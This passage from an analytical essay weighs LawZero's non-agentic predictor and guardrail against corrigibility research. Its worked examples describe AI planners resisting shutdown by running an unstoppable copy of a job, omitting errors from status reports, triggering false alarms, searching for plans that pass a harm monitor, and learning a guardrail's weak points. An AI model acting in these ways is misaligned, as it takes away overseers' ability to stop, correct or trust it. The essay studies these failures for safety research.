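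Limits on computation also restrict agency only indirectly. They can keep developers from training the largest models, since training takes huge numbers of specialised chips that inspectors could count. But once a capable model exists, turning it into an agent may require only a scaffold, which is easy to write and copy. A ban on agents would therefore be much harder to enforce against people who already have a strong predictor than against people who would have to train one.

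The treaty Bengio outlined in the 80,000 Hours interview is less strict about agents. Countries would agree to develop advanced AI only by methods that offer strong assurances of safety, not to use it to dominate others, and to share its benefits. A group of democracies might start the treaty, with verification so that members need not trust each other, and other countries could join later. Wiblin objected that the members could together oppress everyone else, or that one of them might seize control. The treaty would permit agents if their developers could show that they were safe, so it would create demand for corrigibility results if those results could help show this.

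Bengio has also signed calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (Riehl, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026). So far, Canada and Germany have helped more with money than with restrictions. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, and the funding followed seven months later. The announcement also included a promise to help both countries' companies compete globally. In June, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described LawZero's system as oversight for the agents that frontier laboratories are deploying worldwide, according to Patriquin. Judging by this description, the Canadian government expects agents to remain in use.

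### Is "others will do it anyway" self-fulfilling?

Companies also justify their own behaviour by what they expect their rivals to do. In Wiblin's paraphrase, Anthropic thinks the kind of development it expects to do should probably be illegal, but that it has to go ahead because others would do it more dangerously. Bengio agreed that companies reason this way and compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

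Whether the belief that agents will be built anyway causes companies to build them depends on what a company would do if it expected its rivals to hold back. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company then does better by building, whether or not the other builds, so its beliefs about the other don't affect its choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only a rule that changes the payoffs can get both companies to hold back.

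If building alone is worth 2, because a company would rather share a safe world than lead a dangerous one, its best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival builds with probability p, holding back is worth 3(1 − p) and building is worth 2(1 − p) + p, so the company should hold back if p is below one half and build if it is above. Both companies holding back is then a stable outcome, but so is both building, and a widely shared belief that everyone will build is enough to bring about the second, which is worse. A credible inspection scheme could change behaviour in this case even with mild penalties, since it would mainly need to reassure each company that the other is holding back.

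Real companies probably include both kinds, and there are more than two of them. The more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one prefers to build alone. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio argued that the present course is "not inevitable" and that governance and a different training method could correct it. His claim is about what people could do, so it is consistent with a high probability that they will build agents anyway.

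The forecast can also be used to justify making things worse. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether researchers should speed up work on agents, since people will build them anyway and it would be better to do so before language models become even more powerful planners. This conclusion follows only if agents built earlier would be safer, and speeding up also leaves governments less time to agree on limits.

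A funder of modest size can pay for research that would help if agents arrive without doing much to make them arrive, and can still support limits on agents. The main risk is that corrigibility results make agents easier to sell by removing a fault that customers worry about. This effect is real but probably small compared with existing commercial incentives. LawZero's guardrail has the same drawback, since customers will presumably give an agent more freedom once something is checking it.

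### What LawZero has to work with

LawZero has gone from a small charity to a well-funded one in about a year. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that it had raised US$30 million in donations at its launch in June 2025 and over US$35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation. Be Giant reports $40 million at launch, which is apparently the same sum in Canadian dollars. Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million, roughly six times what LawZero had raised from donors.

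According to Riehl, the government money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing facilities in Canada, through a partnership with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero also announced in July 2026 that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, but did not say how much. Patriquin reported that LawZero had about 40 employees that month, and that Sam Ramadori, its co-president, could see this growing to 100 within a year and to well over 300 eventually.

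LawZero's budget is enough for a demonstration but not for a competitor to the largest models. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions of dollars should be enough for a proof of concept, and that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. The proof of concept, which has no results yet, is meant to persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to supply the rest. Adoption of the full design therefore depends on their deciding to spend several times LawZero's budget.

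Bengio described two kinds of experiment to convince them. In the first, researchers would train models with fewer than 10 billion adjustable weights from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. These models would be too small to sell, but the comparison would show whether the new objective makes a model more honest and how it affects capability. In the second, researchers would continue training a larger existing model with the Scientist AI's objective and data format. This would produce a more useful system, but without the mathematical guarantee.

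The second experiment has already run into a difficulty. LawZero found that most open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) score lower on standard benchmarks after a little further training of any kind. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A drop in scores might therefore come from the Scientist AI's objective or simply from training an overfitted model further. Researchers could tell which by giving an identical model the same amount of ordinary further training. Without some such control, a sceptical company could take a drop as proof that honesty reduces performance, and LawZero could dismiss it as a side effect of further training.

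### The plan to sell a guardrail

LawZero does not know what its final product will be. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that it sees several possible paths. Its immediate aim is to build a tool that attaches to existing models and checks them. Saine hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, to build LawZero's method into their systems. She mentions a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude only as a possible last step. Be Giant says the first task is to screen the actions of systems like Claude and Google's Gemini.

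Starting with a guardrail makes sense because companies already use monitors. Bengio says some are small networks trained to recognise particular harms, which a more capable agent might fool, and others are full-scale language models, which are as capable as the agent but may share its faults. Wiblin understood from Anthropic's documents that the company had tried other models as monitors for Mythos, one of its strongest models, and had settled on Mythos itself. Such a company might welcome a monitor trained differently, even a somewhat less intelligent one, because it would be less likely to make the agent's mistakes or excuse them.

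The cost may be acceptable too. Wiblin estimated that building a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computation, because someone has to train two models, and Bengio broadly agreed. But a company that already pays for a full-scale monitor bears much of that cost, so using LawZero's instead could add little.

It is less clear how capable the Predictor must be. When LawZero launched, Bengio said the guardrail had to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). By April 2026 he thought a guardrail would need less computation than an agent, because it specialises in predicting harm. Both can be right for different tasks. A guardrail needs little intelligence to recognise that an agent is about to delete a customer database, but recognising that 10,000 lines of new code contain a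 hidden weakness may take about as much skill as writing them. The lower requirement therefore applies to the routine accidents that customers see most, but catching the subtle sabotage that worries Bengio more requires a guardrail at least as smart as the agent.

The guardrail must also block harmless actions only rarely. Suppose an agent takes 500 harmless actions to complete a task, and the guardrail has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking each one. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Few customers would put up with that. If the guardrail blocked only one harmless action in 100,000, the chance would fall to about 0.5%. Because Bengio's guardrail would block actions whose safety is uncertain, false alarms would be most common in unfamiliar work, where people may most want an agent's help.

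LawZero argues that its design has no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the Predictor useful also makes deception unlikely. Even if that is true, there can still be a trade-off between safety and convenience. An accurate guardrail has to block actions whose risk exceeds its threshold, including some that the user was willing to risk and that would have turned out fine.

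BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out that the guardrail protects people only if AI companies and the organisations that use their systems install it. One advantage is that customers can install it themselves. A bank that runs Claude, for example, could in principle put its own guardrail between Claude and the bank's computers without asking Anthropic. But only the AI companies can put a guardrail on the agents that work inside them. These include AI that conducts AI research, which Bengio considers especially dangerous because it could plant flaws in its successors.

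Bengio thinks those companies lack attention more than money, since competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods. An add-on would take them less effort than a new way of training. Wiblin suggested that a company that was falling behind might take a larger gamble on the full design to overtake its rivals, and Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a candidate. On this evidence, a LawZero guardrail is reasonably likely to see some use within a few years if the 2027 demonstrations go well. The Scientist AI is much less likely to replace mainstream models, and nothing so far suggests that it would do so soon enough to keep companies from deploying capable agents.

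### Why a successful guardrail leaves work for corrigibility research

It would be a mistake to cut funding for corrigibility research in proportion to the chance that non-agentic AI finds a market if most of that chance comes from its use as a guardrail on agents. A guardrail is useful only when an agent proposes actions for it to check, so wide adoption would be a sign that agents were common and that their owners did not fully trust them.

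Using a predictor in place of an agent, by contrast, leaves one fewer agent to correct. For example, a chemist might ask a predictor which compounds are likely to be toxic and then run the tests in person. If most users worked this way, the need for corrigibility research would fall sharply. A funder should therefore count only this kind of adoption as directly removing the problem.

A guardrail can still lower the value of corrigibility research by preventing some of the harm that an uncorrectable agent would do. But it blocks the agent's actions without changing the agent. An agent with the goal of avoiding retraining still has that goal after the guardrail blocks its first attempt, and it may look for another way. Bengio warns that an agent trained separately, with some information about what the guardrail rejects, could learn to find the guardrail's weak points. He does not consider the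 guardrail a complete solution, and values it partly for the extra time it would give.

The two kinds of research may make each other more useful. A guardrail makes mistakes, and an agent that accepts correction will not search for them, so the same guardrail should stop more harm when the agent is corrigible. But success on corrigibility could also shrink LawZero's market. Ramadori told Patriquin that the staff would open champagne if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. That attitude is admirable, but it implies that the product is for a world in which agents remain unsafe.

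### Would developers use corrigibility results?

Anyone who asks whether companies will adopt non-agentic AI should ask the same about corrigibility. A corrigibility proof or training method helps only if the people who build powerful agents apply it. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that a reckless developer will not stop to use safety theory. That applies to both approaches, since such a developer won't use a non-agentic AI as a guardrail either.

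Whether other developers use non-agentic designs depends largely on the safety tax, meaning the lost performance or added cost of making a system safer. Bengio argued that companies take risks because they don't know how to be both safe and competitive, and that most would use a technique that let them be both. Wiblin added that this would depend on the cost. Neither remark is specific to the Scientist AI, so both also apply to corrigibility. Companies would be attracted to a corrigibility method that left an agent just as useful, but would be hard to persuade to use one that made it noticeably slower or more hesitant.

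Customers would pay for part of corrigibility. They want an agent that stops when they tell it to and accepts new instructions, and they will notice quickly if it doesn't. They have less reason to pay for an agent that preserves its developers' ability to correct its successors, or that wouldn't manipulate them in a new situation. These parts matter most in a catastrophe, and customers would rarely notice them in ordinary use. Commercial incentives alone will probably produce agents that look corrigible in daily work, which is less than Soares and colleagues asked for.

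The gap arises because customers bear only some of the cost of an accident. Suppose a safety measure costs a customer $2 per task and prevents an accident that would otherwise happen once in 100,000 tasks. If the accident would cost the customer $100,000, the measure saves them an average of $1 per task, so they decline it. If the accident would also cost other people $10 million, the measure saves $101 per task in total. Liability law or regulation could make the developer or the customer account for the larger figure. The same reasoning applies to guardrails, so new liability rules would raise the adoption of both.

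If Bengio is right about attention, companies will be much quicker to adopt a dataset or training step that fits their current methods than a theory that requires a new kind of agent. Theorists who hope to influence deployed systems would need someone to turn their work into such a step. Once published, a training method can spread at little cost, and it adds no computation when the agent runs, whereas a guardrail requires extra computation for every action.

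A customer or a regulator can add a guardrail to an agent from outside and can usually check that it is running. Corrigibility has to come from the developer, or from someone with access to the model's weights, and it is hard to verify, so a company could advertise its agents as corrigible after only superficial training. Corrigibility results are probably easier to bring into the leading companies' own training, where staff already work on making models accept oversight, while guardrails are probably easier for everyone else to adopt.

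### What would change these estimates

The estimated probability that companies will deploy very capable agents should fall if the main AI powers agree on limits that inspectors can enforce, especially on computation, and companies then visibly cancel projects. Statements of principle should change it very little. It should also fall if insurers' refusals spread until large customers go back to approving each action themselves, or if agents stop improving at long tasks. A serious accident could lower or raise it, because governments might impose restrictions or fund better monitoring. It should rise if companies keep giving agents more responsibility after the incidents of 2026, since that would show how much risk they will accept for the benefits.

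The demonstrations planned for 2027 are the main thing to watch for non-agentic designs. The most informative result would be a head-to-head comparison, repeated by an outside group, in which a model trained with LawZero's method is clearly more honest than an ordinary model of the same size and at least as capable. A signed agreement with Cohere or a larger company would be stronger evidence than further grants, because it would be the first sign of demand from a company that has to ship a product. Published false-alarm rates on real agents would also help. The estimate for non-agentic designs should go down if the demonstrations are delayed by a year or more, or if the guardrail works only with a model as large as the agent.

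Corrigibility research would lose much of its subject matter only if users chose predictors instead of agents. Evidence of this might include hospitals or laboratories buying a Scientist AI for forecasts and diagnoses and cancelling contracts for agents. Sales of guardrails would not be evidence of this, because guardrails are used alongside agents.

Developers will probably become more likely to use corrigibility results if a leading company adopts a published method in a product and reports what it cost, or if customers begin to require in their contracts that agents accept correction. They will probably become less likely to use them if methods that work in small experiments make commercial agents worse at their jobs, or if companies keep only the parts of those methods that customers can see.

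## What happens when a predictor is built into a system that acts

A hybrid system acts in the world and contains a non-agentic model as one of its parts. An agent combined with LawZero's guardrail would be a hybrid, and so would the safer agent that LawZero hopes to build later. LawZero does not claim to have shown that hybrids are safe. In their safety case for the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees do not rule out using it inside an agentic system, and they leave safety cases for agentic scaffolds to future work. When LawZero announced the paper in July 2026, it repeated this limit and said it was researching agentic extensions. Bengio had already given the design of safe agents as the final aim in *Introducing LawZero*.

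How much of the correction problem returns depends on how developers join the predictor to the part that acts.

### Three kinds of hybrid

A **code planner** is an ordinary program that takes a list of possible plans, queries a predictor for each plan's chance of reaching a goal, and carries out the best one. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an honest predictor can estimate how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. He said that enough of these queries amount to a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions.

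A **screened agent** is an agent that a company has trained in the usual way, with a predictor that checks each action before it happens. For example, *AI Safety* (2026) describes a system that proposes to deploy a software patch, while the predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) points out that the predictor does not have to be an agent, because judging whether an action will hurt people requires only prediction.

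A **retrained predictor** is a predictor that developers train further until it chooses actions itself. LawZero's planned agent is closest to this, since Bengio describes a single network that both selects actions and estimates harm. He wants to train it without reinforcement learning, but other people with access to a predictor's weights might not take that precaution.

| Hybrid | Where the goals are | Who can edit them | Which corrigibility conditions return |
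|---|---|---|---|
| Code planner | In the scaffold, as a stated goal and a rule for choosing plans | Anyone with access to the code | Tolerating shutdown, avoiding manipulation and preserving control over copies and successors, because a high-scoring plan may violate any of them. Programmers must add the repair of safeguards. |
| Screened agent | In the agent's weights, mostly unwritten | The agent's developer, by retraining. Operators can edit only the guardrail's list of harms. | All four, for the agent |
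| Retrained predictor | In the instructions it receives, and also in its weights if training rewarded outcomes | Whoever can retrain the weights | All four, and its harm estimates may no longer be honest |

The goals of a screened agent are hard to edit because nobody wrote them down, so an operator can't look up what the agent is pursuing. Bengio explains that a system trained by reinforcement learning keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming, and that training on human approval doesn't specify which behaviour people approve of.

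### An honest predictor and a plan that survives a stop command

Code planners can resist shutdown, though they look like the safest of these hybrids because the predictor has no goals and anyone can read the code.

Suppose a company uses a system built around a predictor to move its customer records to a new server overnight. The job will finish unless somebody stops it, and there is a 10% chance that the operators will send a stop command. One plan runs the job on a single machine that halts on command, so it succeeds with probability 0.90. Another plan also starts a copy of the job on a rented machine that never receives the command. After a stop, the copy would still finish the job 70% of the time, so this plan succeeds with probability 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.97. The system's code selects the plan with the highest predicted probability of success, which is the one with the copy.

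Both estimates are correct, and the Predictor would have returned the same numbers if the code had selected the lowest one. The resistance to shutdown comes from the line of code that picks the highest. This is the same calculation the stamp collector made, except that separate components now do the forecasting and the choosing.

Whether a guardrail prevents this depends on what its designers count as harm. If they list only physical injury, the guardrail allows the plan with the copy, because moving records injures nobody. If they also list people losing the ability to stop the system, the Predictor will assign that harm a high probability and the scaffold will block the plan. The planner then uses the plan that scores 0.90. The lost 0.07 is a safety tax, though a company with good reason to stop the job would not mind the lower score.

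Someone still has to specify what counts as losing the ability to stop the system. A plan could use one machine and leave the stop command working, but send the operators status reports that omit the errors customers have noticed. If this cuts the chance of a stop from 10% to 2% because the operators no longer know they should stop the job, the plan scores 0.98 and beats both of the others. To block it, the designers must also count misleading the people in charge as a loss of that ability. Soares and colleagues prohibit such deception in their second condition for a corrigible agent. A plan might also erase the old server early, so that the stop command works but using it would destroy data.

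Bengio and colleagues give escape from human oversight as an example of harm, and describe it as the system taking actions that "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Every difficult case depends on whether the reduction counts as meaningful.

LawZero's partial answer is that vague wording should make the guardrail more cautious. The Predictor spreads its probability over the possible readings of a statement. If it gives 20% to a reading on which misleading reports count as a loss of oversight, the estimated probability of harm from the plan with such reports is at least 20%, which is probably enough to block it. This is an advantage over a coded rule with one fixed meaning. But it helps only if the designers mentioned oversight, since no sensible reading of "physical injury" covers a misleading report. It also causes more false alarms.

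### Searching for plans that pass

The safety case for the Predictor can hold with an imperfect definition of harm because no training process optimizes against that definition. But a planner that compares many plans and keeps the best one that passes the harm check optimizes against the definition even without training.

Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one in 10,000 of the plans that undermine human control. If the planner considers 50,000 such plans, about five will pass. Undermining control often makes a plan more likely to succeed, so the planner may well rank one of those five highest. Designers can reduce the risk by limiting the search or by accepting a plan that is good enough instead of seeking the best one, but either may reduce performance.

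No guardrail can be perfect in general. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block all dangerous programs and allow all others, if "dangerous" is a non-trivial property of what a program does. The theorem doesn't rule out a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program along with some safe ones, and LawZero wants its guardrail to err in that direction. False alarms are therefore to be expected, but the theorem is only a weak reason to give up on guardrails.

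Blocking an action can also do damage, so a guardrail for an agent needs a conservative default action, as Bengio and colleagues note. In the records example, a block halfway through the move could leave half the customers on each server. Even with an honest predictor, somebody has to work out in advance how the system can stop safely at each stage of its work.

### Can people simply edit the code?

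LawZero responds to worries about agency by putting the agency in a scaffold of auditable code. The safety case requires every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria. If a planner starts making copies of itself, a programmer can change the goal in the code and run it again, and the code has no preference about being edited.

This reply is strong for planners that do short jobs. If a planner runs for a minute, waits for a person and keeps no plan between runs, a badly chosen goal leads to one bad plan, and the programmer can fix the goal before the next run. Nobody can fix a screened agent's goal this way, because its weights contain no line specifying it.

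The reply is weaker once a plan is under way, because people who can read the goal may not be able to change it in time. Editing the planner's code does not affect the copy of the job on the rented machine. If the planner looks a month ahead, the Predictor will also correctly forecast that a programmer might change the goal during that month. Plans that keep the programmer out will then score higher, for the same reason that the plan with the copy did.

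Knowing a system's goal is also little help in predicting its plans. For example, an instruction to raise sales by 10% this quarter is easy to understand, but an auditor who reads it learns almost nothing about which of a million possible plans will score highest.

A model that only assigns probabilities to statements does not write plans, so the system also needs something to generate them. LawZero describes the Scientist AI as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. If developers use an ordinary language model as the generator, its implicit goals can influence which plans the Predictor evaluates. For example, a generator that never proposed a plan involving its own replacement could bias the outcome even if the Predictor ranked every proposal fairly and the scaffold's code looked harmless.

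Finally, people can deliberately make a system unsafe. In the 2025 talk, Bengio said that anyone who has an open-weight model can delete the lines containing its safety conditions. He also told 80,000 Hours that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of Bengio's proposals, concludes that keeping a predictor free of scaffolding is a matter of governance, since no theorem about training can prevent someone from adding a scaffold. That is true, but it is only a weak reason to do corrigibility research, because a person who wants an uncontrollable agent will not use a method for making agents corrigible either.

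### The Bayesian harm bound

How well screening an agent works depends largely on how far people can trust an estimate of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is right. A guardrail that averages over theories may miss a danger predicted only by a theory given little weight. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

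They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The majority could outvote that member, but the highest estimate of the risk of harm cannot be lower than the correct one. However, a large enough committee will include someone who predicts disaster from any action, so the guardrail has to drop theories that the data make too implausible.

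It ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if that probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept.

For example, suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and imply that an action has a 0.1%, 2% and 60% chance of causing harm. The weighted average is about 3.6%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 5% would allow the action if it used the average. A guardrail with α = 0.01 keeps all three theories and uses the highest estimate, 60%, so it blocks the action. With α = 0.1, it drops the least likely theory, because 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total. The estimate then falls to 2%, which is lower than the average.

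The main theorem says that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept,

for every action at every time. The proof uses the fact that evidence seldom counts heavily against the truth. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ, so the true theory probably stays on the list. The observations do not have to be independent of each other. This is important because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

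A simpler result applies to independent observations from a fixed source. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. It holds only once there is enough data, and the theorem does not specify how much is enough.

The main bound can be extremely conservative. Suppose designers want 99% confidence, so δ = 0.01, and the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million. Then α must be below one in a hundred million, and the guardrail has to account for some theories that the data have almost ruled out.

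Bengio and colleagues tried the 2024 method in a toy gambling game. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent chose one of ten options, and a reward above a set level made the machine explode and ended the game. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than simple averaging. The agent still caused many explosions under a guardrail that knew the true probabilities but allowed risks of up to 10% per turn. Taking a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives about a 93% chance of at least one explosion (1 − 0.9^25).

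This is a fair test of the idea but gives little support for using it on real agents. The game had at most 1,024 theories to compare, and the true one was always among them. The paper lists six open problems, including how to estimate these probabilities for realistic models and how to prevent an agent from learning the guardrail's loopholes.

The method also depends on how designers define harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. The two fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. Once an agent has tampered with the records, new data will favour the theory about records, and the guardrail may learn to ignore unrecorded harm. Bengio and colleagues show that the guardrail could avoid the first act of tampering if tampering itself counts as harm, but as with the stop command, people have to think of this beforehand.

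### What the critique gets right

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* accepts the proofs of the harm bound but questions their conditions. The most important condition is realizability, which requires that the true theory be among those the system considers and start with a probability above zero. The paper argues that the bound offers no protection without this condition. It also argues that checking the condition would amount to solving the original safety problem, because it would mean checking that the system's picture of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible. Another objection is that the proofs need a countable set of theories, meaning one whose members could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

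The countability objection is minor, because the theories that can be written as a finite text or program form a countable set. Realizability, the assumption that the true theory is in the set being considered, is a more serious problem. The critique doesn't account for a remark in the 2024 paper that, if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But the closest theory overall can still be badly wrong about a rare disaster, since an error that matters once in a million cases barely affects how well a theory fits the data. The bound is therefore least reliable for catastrophes, which are the main reason a funder would want it.

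The charge of circularity is overstated, though. The bound replaces a question about an agent's motives with one about a predictor's accuracy. People can test accuracy on the many ordinary harms that agents cause, whereas an agent with bad motives may behave well whenever it recognises a test. Changing the question in this way would be progress even without a proof that covers everything.

LawZero's 2026 safety case doesn't remove the need for something like the older bound. The safety case measures danger by the posterior's forecasts, and Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't show whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. If the correct theory has only a minority of the posterior's weight, a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly may still approve a harmful action. Designers could lower the threshold to compensate, but they would have to guess by how much.

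### Training a predictor to act

Bengio treats screening as a stopgap because a separately trained agent could learn the guardrail's weak points. He told 80,000 Hours that the situation is "hopeless" against a fully adversarial agent.

His alternative is to train a single network both to choose actions and to estimate harm. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are. Where its harm estimates are unreliable, developers could limit how hard it optimizes its actions, and the guardrail could reject actions. Bengio says that the same kind of mathematics as for the Predictor gives such an agent an exponentially small chance of achieving a harmful goal that is too difficult for an untrained network to reach by luck. The July safety case doesn't include this argument.

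The network would learn to act from records of what happened when any agent acted, without being rewarded for its own results. It would learn which actions are likely given that a goal is reached, and a user would supply the goal. In the records example, suppose the obedient plan and the plan with the copy are equally likely to begin with. Given success, the probability of the plan with the copy is 0.97/(0.90 + 0.97), or about 52%, whereas the code planner selects that plan every time. If the user also specifies that the operators keep control, the probability of the plan with the copy falls to almost zero.

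This seems to be the most promising idea for a safe hybrid so far, but it has two weaknesses. The user or designer still has to define what keeping control means. There is also commercial pressure, because a system that chooses the better plan only 52% of the time gives up some performance. Customers will want a version that chooses it more often, and each increase brings the system closer to the code planner.

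Joint training also puts the harm estimates and the choice of actions in the same weights. If a developer used reinforcement learning as a shortcut, the network could gain reward by underestimating the harm of profitable actions. Keeping an unchanged copy of the original Predictor as the guardrail would protect the estimates, but the agent would then learn separately from its guardrail, which Bengio wants to avoid. He proposes training them together and never rewarding outcomes. Nobody has yet shown that an agent trained this way can compete with one trained by reinforcement learning.

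### Which corrigibility results would transfer to hybrids

If developers mostly build hybrids, some corrigibility research will become more useful and some less. Definitions transfer best, because every hybrid with a guardrail needs a description of correctability that covers copies, misleading reports, and stop commands that work but are too disruptive to use. The conditions that Soares and colleagues proposed are a first draft of such a description, and LawZero's example of escape from oversight is much less detailed.

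Results about agents that maximise something apply directly to code planners, perhaps better than to today's language models, whose goals are unclear. Suppose the company's programmers try to fix the planner by counting a stopped job as a success. If the operators stop the job one time in ten, and it otherwise fails by itself one time in twenty, the obedient plan scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.955. A plan that guarantees a stop by sending the operators a false alarm scores 1.00. Soares and colleagues described this trap in 2015, so a programmer who knew their work would not need to discover it on a live system.

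Proposed goals that leave an agent indifferent to shutdown would also be easier to use with a code planner than with a language model. A programmer could write such a goal into the scaffold, provided the Predictor can estimate the quantities in the goal. For a language model, someone has to find a training method that instils the goal and then check that it worked. Success at LawZero could therefore make this kind of theory more valuable, if the theory is sound.

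Methods for training agents to accept correction would transfer less evenly. They are as useful for screened agents as for any others, because the guardrail doesn't change the agent's goals. A code planner has no learned goals to train, except any in its plan generator. Rewarding a retrained predictor for good behaviour would break the rule against rewarding outcomes, so LawZero would have to get the same result another way. Tests of whether a system interferes with shutdown would work on all three, because they measure what the whole system does.

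A funder who expects LawZero's approach to succeed should therefore move corrigibility money toward definitions, theory and tests before considering cutting the total. If screened agents remain the usual product for the next several years, as the market for guardrails suggests, work on training methods will be at least as valuable as work on those three areas.

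## Whether theory shows that corrigibility research is intractable

Even if agents become common, a funder should not pay for corrigibility research that cannot succeed. MIRI, whose researchers helped found the field, makes the most pessimistic case in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* and *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, two online supplements to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

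### A button that switches goals

In MIRI's puzzle, an agent should pursue one utility function, U1, until someone presses a button, and another, U2, from then on. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. U1 might stand for following the user's instructions, and U2 for shutting down with as few side effects as possible. The agent should also leave the button and its own code alone, and put the same button on any machine it builds.

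If a programmer writes code that swaps the functions when someone presses the button, the agent will still judge everything by U1 until the button is pressed. So, like the stamp collector, it will try to keep people from pressing it. If the agent can edit its own code, it will delete the lines that make the swap.

The next idea is to build the switch into the agent's utility function. Let V equal U1 if nobody ever presses the button and U2 if somebody does. An agent that maximises V has no reason to delete the switching code, but it will cause or prevent a press, depending on which gives V a higher value.

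Rescaling the functions so that the agent expects the same score from each works only until its expectations change. Suppose it expects 100 from both. If a supplier then goes bankrupt and the agent's expected score on U1 falls to 60, shutting down would still score 100, so the agent wants someone to press the button. If good luck had instead raised its expected score on U1 to 140, it would want to prevent a press.

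According to MIRI, some cleverer repairs amount to making the agent believe that nobody can ever press the button. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of a setback, and is worth 20 if the setback occurs and 100 if it doesn't, for an average of 60. The agent could arrange for any setback to terrify its users into pressing the button. Since the agent ignores futures in which the button is pressed, it would then consider only futures without a setback, and would expect 100 instead of 60.

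This last failure may be avoidable. One commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong repost of the MIRI texts, argued that an old proposal for making agents indifferent to the button, plus a known correction, solves the narrow puzzle. Another pointed to a proposal by John Wentworth in which the agent asks, roughly, what would happen if something held the button unpressed, rather than what is likely given that nobody has pressed it. Holding the button unpressed leaves the chance of a setback at one half, so the agent gains nothing by terrifying people. But corrigibility requires more than indifference, because an agent that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to keep it working.

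MIRI ran workshops on the puzzle with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a really good solution. The MIRI researchers add that these workshops did not exhaust the subject. They say that people have put far less effort into it than into string theory, and that nobody has offered salaries for it close to the seven figures that companies pay people to make AI more capable.

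They also regret presenting the problem as one about shutdown, when they were asking how an agent could keep learning its preferences from people. Such an agent might remove the machinery that does the learning, or manipulate people into stating preferences that are easy to satisfy. It might also predict where the learning would end, and then ignore people who say it has gone wrong.

### Why MIRI expects real systems to be worse

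MIRI concedes that real AI systems don't have utility functions that programmers can set directly. It compares the puzzle to a textbook exercise about a ball on a frictionless slope, arguing that someone who can't solve the simple case will struggle more with the real one.

For real systems, MIRI argues that corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with how general intelligence works. An agent solves hard problems largely by finding unanticipated strategies and getting around obstacles, including its programmers' safeguards. Programmers could try to make an exception for correction, but MIRI expects any such exception to be fragile. It also expects training to produce behaviour that looks corrigible in tests but diverges from real corrigibility as the agent becomes more capable. Trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible would probably ruin at least one of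 the two.

This argument is a good reason to distrust restrictions added to a powerful planner. The code planner got around an obstacle by keeping a copy of its job running where a stop command couldn't reach it. The argument is less convincing as a claim about all intelligence. Good engineers also look for ways around obstacles, but most don't try to defeat a client's right to cancel the project. People have other motives for restraint, including fear of being caught, so the comparison shows only that skill at solving problems can coexist with accepting correction.

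MIRI concludes that corrigibility "doesn't seem like a live possibility today", though it might become important if researchers many decades from now are much better at giving AI goals. It recommends a halt, which is different from switching to another design. MIRI thinks nobody should be pushing AI as far as it will go, because developers must align an AI before it can overpower people, and the alignment must then hold under conditions that nobody can safely test. A funder who cites this pessimism as a reason to move money to non-agentic AI should explain why the same difficulty would not affect a very capable Predictor.

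### Thornley's three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) replaces MIRI's general pessimism with exact conditions. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed. Thornley first assumes that this choice affects only the probability that the button is pressed.

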